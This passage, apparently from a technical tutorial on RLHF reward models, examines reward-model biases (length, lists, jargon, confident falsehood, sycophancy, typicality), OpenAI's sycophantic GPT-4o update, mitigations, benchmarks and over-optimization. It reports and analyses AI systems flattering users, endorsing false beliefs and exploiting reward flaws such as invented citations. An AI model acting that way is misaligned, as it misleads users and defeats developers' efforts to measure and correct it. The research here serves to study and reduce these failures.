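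A reward model's bias toward a feature can have several origins. Labelers may favor the feature themselves, in which case the model is predicting their preferences correctly. The model may exaggerate a slight human preference, which shows up when people and the model judge the same pairs. Or the pretrained language model may already have the bias before it is trained on comparisons.

### Length

In the OpenAI summarization project, labelers improved summaries with small edits. Stiennon and colleagues then measured how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version.

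| | All improving edits | Edits that shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 82.8% | 62.6% |

People were also less likely to choose an improvement when it made the summary shorter, so they share some of the preference for length. But the rate at which they chose improvements fell by 8 percentage points, while the reward model's fell by 20. The reward model also responded to content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

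The policies learned to write longer summaries even though the team had tried to prevent this bias by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the feedback-trained policies' summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised one, and the rest was apparently a real improvement.

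### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Responses in ordinary comparisons differ in many features at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to contain more of it, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of machine rewriting would be present in both. Three people and four reward models judged each pair. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

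On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this is ordinary noise in human labels, but the features differed greatly:

- **Lists.** The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. People mostly did too, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs.
- **Length.** The reward models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, more often than people did.
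- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

A reward model with this taste for jargon might well score C, the technical explanation of the blue sky, above A, the clear one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response contained a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The labels therefore clearly favored lists but only slightly favored jargon, and people did not prefer jargon when it was the only difference between responses. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany real expertise. The reward models seem to have exaggerated a weak pattern, but the study measured only finished reward models, so it can't rule out that they inherited a preference for jargon from pretraining.

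Looking at one feature at a time can also miss a bias. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models explicit measurements of each response's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal. They trained on Anthropic's 2022 data and found that combinations of features influenced the scores more than single features, which had weak effects. For example, a reward model could give higher scores to longer refusals and to shorter answers, and still show almost no overall preference for length.

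### Confident falsehood

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the worse of two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work, although that response contained subtle inaccuracies. The example came from a small test set that people had written by hand. In the three examples where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance.

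Bai and colleagues suggest that the human-written text contributed to the problem, because the reward models had been trained only on responses written by language models. The labels are another likely cause, because workers who do little fact-checking can easily prefer a response that states an error confidently.

These were exceptions. The reward model was right on 86% of the test set, compared with an average of 75% for people.

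### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is seeking approval at the expense of accuracy, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether preference data reward it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They predicted the preference labels from these features alone with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

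With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors that a response would be chosen, though no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so the data favored both truthfulness and agreement with the user, and the outcome depended on which the data favored more when the two conflicted.

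"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested reward models on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions as fact. For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response, which agrees with the user, above a correction without an explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

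The 95% figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement. The corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related reward model. Length, detail and polish could all have contributed to the figure.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to a user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistakes.

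*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can either increase or reduce agreement with a user's false beliefs. Because reinforcement learning weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Suppose a policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and every response that does so scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The rate rises to 54% with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and to 98% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. If the corrections scored higher, the same training would reduce agreement.

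One study tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, it generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N responses, made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A modest average effect can therefore hide large changes in opposite directions.

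Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. Anthropic collected its 2022 data this way. The suggestion is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Labels aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. They separated two behaviors:

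- **Deferring to a claim in the prompt.** Every pretrained model shifted toward an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. This tendency comes from pretraining.
- **Giving in to an objection.** When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave in more often than the pretrained model it came from. Some of these versions had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so preference data can't be the sole cause.

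Earlier studies had disagreed about the origin, partly because they counted only changed answers. If a claim moves two models by 2 units of log odds, one that favored its own answer by 1 unit will switch, while one that favored it by 3 won't. The second model looks more independent, but the claim influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues tested models that write responses. Reward models start from the same kinds of model and may inherit the first tendency, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

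### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

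The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

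A useful signal can favor flattery if it has too much weight. Suppose the primary reward model scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while a model of users' votes scores flattery 2 points above the correction. With 10% of the weight on the vote model and the rest on the primary model, the correction scores 0.7 points higher overall, but with 40% on the vote model, flattery scores 0.2 points higher.

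OpenAI's normal checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes used in training, so it was poorly suited to finding a bias in them.

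OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account gives the weights of the signals or results for versions without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from user feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Familiar phrasing

People tend to like what they have met before, and text that is easy to read can seem truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers therefore favor conventional responses over equally good unusual ones. They call this *typicality bias* and measure how conventional a response is by its probability under a pretrained language model:

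$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's actual usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The estimates of $\alpha$ come from 6,874 HelpSteer pairs in which both responses had the same correctness rating. In these pairs, the response that was more probable per token tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

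If the reference policy is that pretrained model, the best policy under the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}.$$

When responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. When someone asks for a joke about coffee, many jokes would do equally well, but the policy may tell the same one nearly every time.

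The size of this effect is uncertain because the formula uses the probability of the whole response, but the estimates of $\alpha$ come from probabilities per token. The table gives the result under both readings of $\alpha$ for three equally funny jokes, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| No typicality bias | 50% | 30% | 20% |
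| $\alpha = 0.57$ on the whole response | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.57$ per token, with ten-token jokes | 59% | 27% | 14% |

The per-token reading matches the measurement better, and on that reading the narrowing is mild and weakens as responses get longer. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality, and the more conventional one may have been clearer, which would be a good reason to rate it as more helpful. In the summarization test described earlier, labelers showed no preference for the more probable of the best policy's summaries, though that test didn't correct for length.

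Typicality is only one possible cause of a narrow range of responses. Any consistent difference in score between equally good responses has a similar effect. *Verbalized Sampling* acknowledges other causes from earlier work, including supervised fine-tuning and rigid chat templates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls, which it links to training on instructions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that responses can also be more varied than the human data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

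The evidence for a typicality bias in HelpSteer's ratings is fairly good, but it is much less certain that the bias plays a central role in narrowing the range of policies' responses. Testing that claim would require training policies on labels with and without the bias.

### Removing the biases

Stiennon and colleagues limited the length of summaries in their data, which kept the differences in length small but didn't remove the length bias. A limit is also impractical for general requests, because some need one word and others need several pages. Correcting for length during evaluation gives a fairer measure of progress but leaves the reward model unchanged.

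**Adding altered pairs.** Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response. They mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

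| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method worked best on features where the reward models had differed most from people. It did not help with lists, which the reward models already favored about as often as people did, or with flattery, which they favored less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, but with only 100 test pairs per feature, the increases could also be due to chance.

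The design of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely, because the added feature is always in the losing response. If GPT-4o rewrote D, the false mirror story, as a numbered list, the rewrite should still lose to A. But after many such pairs, a reward model could learn to score every list lower, including a list of assembly steps. Comparing a response with a copy that differs only in the feature would isolate its effect better, and people could then decide for each prompt whether the feature helps.

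**Penalizing the feature.** Engineers can also subtract points for a feature directly. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing it:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda A(x, y),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, with a constant advantage of 0.5 for agreement, $\lambda$ would be 0.5. The policy would then endorse the false belief 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty prevents amplification but leaves whatever sycophancy the policy started with.

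Penalizing agreement also requires a program that can recognize it, which is difficult when a response hints at agreement or avoids the question. The program must apply the penalty only when the user is wrong, or the policy will learn to contradict users who are right. During training, the policy may also find ways to flatter users without triggering the penalty. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own correction in a full training run, but they cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

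**Changing the instructions.** Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Responses chosen by these scores were more truthful than those chosen by the original scores. Adding the request takes almost no extra effort, but it can't supply knowledge the reward model lacks. On the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model still chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time when given 4,096 responses from a policy told to be sycophantic. A judge that always knew the truth would have chosen a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available in those cases.

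**Asking for several responses.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues address typicality by changing the prompt rather than the reward model. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the policy for five responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. Average diversity scores for jokes were 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with probabilities. For stories, they were 22.2, 29.6 and 34.7. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers without them, or slightly worse. Either prompt can recover variety that the policy still has, but a user who asks for one joke will probably get a typical one.

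## Testing on held-out comparisons

Before using a reward model to train a policy, developers can test it on comparisons that were not in its training data. This takes little compute because the reward model only has to score existing responses. According to Malik and colleagues, running their benchmark takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion.

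### New comparisons and new labelers

The basic measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeler preferred. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among labelers keeps even the best possible reward model below 100%. Small test sets give imprecise estimates of accuracy. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

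Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the score gap, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 5. Engineers therefore usually track the loss on held-out comparisons as well.

A reward model might learn the habits of particular labelers instead of preferences that others share. To check this, the InstructGPT team divided its labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time, with three random seeds for each combination. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy (± 0.4), and those of the left-out group with 69.6% (± 0.9). Most of what they had learned therefore carried over to new people. However, the labelers all worked on the same project under the same instructions, so accuracy could fall further with people recruited differently.

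Anthropic also compared its reward models' choices with those of its own researchers. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers' labels. This is probably because fitting a reward model to many labels averages out some of the individual labelers' mistakes.

### Splitting the data

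Randomly assigning individual comparisons to training and test sets can make a reward model look better than it is. When a labeler ranks nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons. If 5% of all comparisons go to the test set, a response in a test comparison usually has nearly all of its other seven comparisons in the training set. The reward model may then predict the test result correctly because it has memorized which response usually won. The training set can also imply the test result. If it shows that a labeler ranked A above B and B above C, the labeler must have ranked A above C. Engineers avoid both problems by putting all the comparisons for a prompt in the same set.

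Splitting a conversation between the training and test sets can also leak answers. Anthropic's workers continued each conversation from the response they picked, so the prompt for the second comparison contains the winner of the first. If the first comparison is in the test set and the second is in the training set, the training data shows which response won. All comparisons from a conversation therefore need to be in the same set.

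Data can also leak between the training and test sets through users, because one customer may send the same request hundreds of times with small changes. The InstructGPT team split its prompts by user account, so no customer in the test set also appeared in the training set. This split can still miss duplicates when different customers copy the same prompt from the web. Finding those requires a search for near-duplicates.

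The best split depends on what developers want to know. They can hold out some labelers to test whether the scores match the preferences of new people, or hold out the most recent comparisons to test whether the scores are accurate for responses from a newer policy.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the win rates its score gaps imply match the rates at which people choose. To measure this, engineers group held-out comparisons by the size of the gap $\Delta$ and calculate how often labelers chose the higher-scoring response in each group. For a calibrated reward model, that share follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

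$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

For example, the higher-scoring response should win 73% of comparisons with a gap of 1. If it wins 80%, the reward model is underconfident, and the gap should have been $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If every gap were too small by the same factor, engineers could fix the error by multiplying all scores by 1.39, which wouldn't change any ranking.

Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap for Anthropic's 2022 reward models. They set aside 35% of their data for this instead of the usual 5%, to have enough comparisons at every gap size. A reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

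Good calibration lets developers predict how often people will prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's. If each new response scores 1 point higher than the old one, people should prefer the new one about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues limit this claim to responses like those in the training data and to scores within the range they tested. They found serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher.

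A reward model can be well calibrated and still rank responses poorly. If it gave every response the same score, it would predict a 50% win rate for every pair. That prediction is correct on average if the responses appear in random order, but the model couldn't rank anything. Errors in opposite directions on different types of prompt can also cancel out, so it helps to plot calibration separately for each type.

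### When both responses are good

Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on only those comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold. The higher they set the threshold, the lower the accuracy. They give three reasons:

- **Harder judgments.** Telling two sophisticated responses apart may take more ability than spotting a bad one.
- **Less training data.** Very good responses are rare in the dataset, so the reward model has few examples of what separates them.
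- **Smaller gaps.** Two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, so their order is less certain.

The last reason would lower accuracy even if the reward model judged good responses as well as any others. If every gap were 2 in ordinary pairs and 0.5 in pairs of good responses, a calibrated reward model's accuracy would fall from 88% to 62%. Calibration can help separate the causes, because an accuracy of 62% on the good pairs would match the gaps, while 55% would mean that the reward model was overconfident about those pairs. Selecting pairs by the reward model's own scores also selects responses it overrates, so selecting them by an independent measure of quality would give a cleaner test.

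Comparisons between acceptable responses are the hard case, and also the most common one in use. A reward model can reach a high average accuracy by ranking A, the clear explanation of the blue sky, above D, the false mirror story. But a good policy rarely produces anything like D. Its samples are mostly variations on A and B, and best-of-N has to choose among the top few. Bai and colleagues therefore expect diminishing returns from reinforcement learning once a policy's scores are high.

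### Controlled edits

Controlled tests change one thing at a time to find out what a reward model notices.

The larger of two reward models did better on both tests from OpenAI's summarization project described earlier. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, while people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%.

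The larger model made fewer than half as many errors as the smaller one on the role swap (2.8% against 7.1%), but only about a sixth fewer on the edits. Reversing the roles makes a summary wrong, which leaves less room for opinion than judging whether an edit improves it.

The project also tested whether the reward models had learned about summaries in general or only about Reddit posts. On news articles, which were not in their training data, the smaller model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the larger model 66.5%. Labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

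Controlled tests can also check for bias. Bai and colleagues had their reward models score sentences such as "The CEO was a lady", using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered words. They compared score differences between genders ("lady" and "gentleman") with differences within a gender ("gentleman" and "boyfriend"). The differences within a gender were at least as large, so the choice of word seemed to matter as much as the gender. That variation could still hide a small but consistent preference for one gender.

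### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same examples. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model must score the one right response higher than three wrong ones, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots.

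| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses | How the labels were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the rule | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Reach a wrong answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then people |
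| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it shouldn't fulfill | Comply | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer a slightly different prompt | People checked the method, but not every example |
| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers | Incorrect answers | People |

Some of the factual errors were natural mistakes, while others came from models instructed to make subtle errors. In one example, a response about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes, so a test made only of planted errors would overstate how well they detect errors.

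For instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a poor response that obeyed the rule might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it wouldn't be clear which should rank higher. Malik and colleagues also removed the most restrictive rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them often ruined the response.

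In the safety domain, the right response is always the one that declines, so a reward model that favored every refusal would do well. The researchers left out several categories in which people disagree about what a model should do.

The next table shows 2025 results for four leading models. All four predate the current generation of language models, so the scores are a better guide to which domains are hard than to how well the best models do now.

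| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **82.1** | **79.5** | **76.5** |

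Skywork's reward model had the highest average score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher in mathematics and LMUnit scored 9 points higher on Ties. The average gives each domain equal weight regardless of how many prompts it has, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Instruction following has only 160 prompts, so a score near 66 there has a standard error of almost 4 points.

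### Scoring several correct answers

The Ties domain comes closest to the problem of ranking acceptable responses. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many incorrect ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring some correct answers to others.

The score combines two checks. The first is whether the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread from the best to the worst correct answer. Suppose three reward models give these scores:

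| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Green (correct) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Violet (correct) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Pink (incorrect) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Margin between correct and incorrect | 1.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Result | Passes both | Passes only the first | Fails both |

Models 1 and 2 would both score perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test, but they would train very different policies. If all four answers start out equally probable and $\beta$ is 1, reinforcement learning with Model 2 would make red 33 times as probable as violet, and violet only twice as probable as pink, so the policy would mostly learn to say "red". With Model 1, red would be 1.6 times as probable as violet, and violet 6 times as probable as pink.

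The test covers only questions whose correct answers form a clear set. It doesn't show whether a reward model would give similar scores to two equally good explanations in different words. Testing that would require many labels per pair to establish that people are evenly divided between the two.

### When the best response depends on the request

Most benchmarks assume that a good response is good for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether reward models can change their ranking when the prompt asks for something different. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.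 Each prompt has two paraphrases.

Each of the four responses is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt, for example by always favoring the longest response, would therefore do no better than chance, picking the right response exactly 25% of the time.

| Reward model | Correct pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
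| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The Skywork model in the first row scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, which also mostly requires picking one response out of four. Its general accuracy therefore doesn't reveal that it is weak at matching a response to its audience, which a model must do to rank A above C for a ten-year-old.

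When Qwen3-235B ranked all four responses at once, it was as accurate as the Skywork model, but rewording the prompt usually changed its ranking (last column). High consistency alone isn't enough, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

Language models wrote all the responses and new prompts, and people checked a random 20% of the sets. Some prompts may suit two responses almost equally well, which would make the scores look worse than they should.

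### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests individual users' preferences. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that also records what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. People rated both kinds from 1 to 5. The responses that avoided the user's points averaged 4.3 to 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but below 1.5 for meeting the user's needs.

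The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When also given the list of what the user wanted, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Skywork's leading model on RewardBench 2 scored 67% to 72%, and an older 7-billion-parameter reward model, InternLM2, beat it in two of the three subjects.

Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalization, but their main test gave the models no information about the user. It measured how often general ideas of quality happen to match one person's wishes. Part of the above-chance accuracy may arise because the preferred responses also had slightly higher ratings for general quality. Style could also contribute, since simple classifiers given only features such as common function words or sentence length told the preferred responses from the others with 61% to 65% accuracy.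 However, those classifiers were trained on examples from the benchmark, and paraphrasing all the responses changed the reward models' accuracy by no more than about 2 points.

In a separate experiment on personalization, adding a user's past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. When another model first turned this history into a list of the user's likely preferences, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. The reward models were better at applying stated preferences than at inferring them from past questions.

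### Cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each in its own language. The prompts are about everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. Each prompt has one right response, which a model wrote using reference material about the culture, and three wrong ones, which drew on mismatched material.

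The table compares CARB with M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Random guessing scores 50% on M-RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses, and 25% on CARB.

| Model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3 | 76.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 90.1 | 72.6 |
| RRM-7B | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.1 | 62.6 |

The last two models differ by less than 3 points on general questions in these languages, but by almost 22 points on cultural ones. RRM-7B is a reasoning model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of such models to training mostly on mathematics and code. Suitable training data can narrow the gap. Retraining another reasoning model, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, on comparisons that included cultural ones raised its CARB score from 54.6 to 75.5, but its general score by only 1.4 points.

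Zhang and colleagues also edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. The strongest reward models' scores changed most when an edit altered the cultural content, while weaker models' scores changed more when an edit removed the name of the culture, translated the response or rephrased it.

Values were the hardest of the four areas and the least likely to have a single right answer. The prompts come from the World Values Survey, which records a range of opinions within each country, so a reward model can lose points for preferring a view that many people in that country hold.

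### Contamination and labels from models

A benchmark overstates a reward model's ability if the model was trained on the benchmark's prompts or responses. The original RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests, which makes such overlap more likely. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less for other developers' models than for those the researchers trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original.

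Contamination could explain the drop, but so could the added difficulty of choosing among four responses instead of two. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3$). In practice errors overlap, so accuracy usually falls less than this.

Shared prompts can also make a benchmark seem better at predicting a policy's performance than it is. If the same mathematics problems test both the reward model and the policy, the two scores may agree for that reason alone. Malik and colleagues therefore checked their prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. RMGAP takes its starting tasks from well-known benchmarks, including MATH-500 and HumanEval, so the underlying problems may be in a reward model's training data even though the final prompts are new.

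Labels from language models bring other errors. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the models disagreed. Suppose two judges each mislabel 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, about 1% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If they make half of their mistakes on the same responses, almost 6% will be. A reward model that judged those responses correctly would lose points on them. Discarding disagreements also removes many of the hardest cases.

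Reward models may also favor writing like that of their own base model. On 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives somewhat higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose good responses all came from one family of models would therefore favor reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using responses from 20 models, but Personalized RewardBench uses responses from a single model, which also scores highest on the benchmark.

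Developers can avoid most of these problems with a private test set made from their own users' prompts and their current policy's responses. Three human labels for each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $1,500 at $0.50 per label. Developers need to replace the set regularly, because if they keep choosing the reward model that scores best on the same 1,000 pairs, their choices will gradually overfit to those pairs.

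## Testing a reward model in use

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Once developers optimize a policy against the reward model's scores, the policy's responses shift toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that are rare in the test data.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's explanations of the blue sky cites an invented study, and the reward model scores each of these 5 points above every other explanation. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one invented study, so this flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect. But if the policy writes 1,000 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, the user gets an invented study 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning would raise the share of invented studies from 0.1% to 13% with a $\beta$ of 1, and to 96% with a $\beta$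 of 0.5.

*Over-optimization* means pushing a policy toward higher reward model scores after human judgments of its responses have stopped improving. Detecting it requires new responses from the optimized policy and a judge other than the reward model.

### What each use demands of the scores

Best-of-N can return only responses that the policy might have written anyway. The reward model has to put a good response first. It could rank the other N − 1 at random without affecting the result. The KL divergence between best-of-N and ordinary sampling is approximately

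$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.6 for 4 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 therefore takes about 60 times as much computation but only triples the divergence.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of each response:

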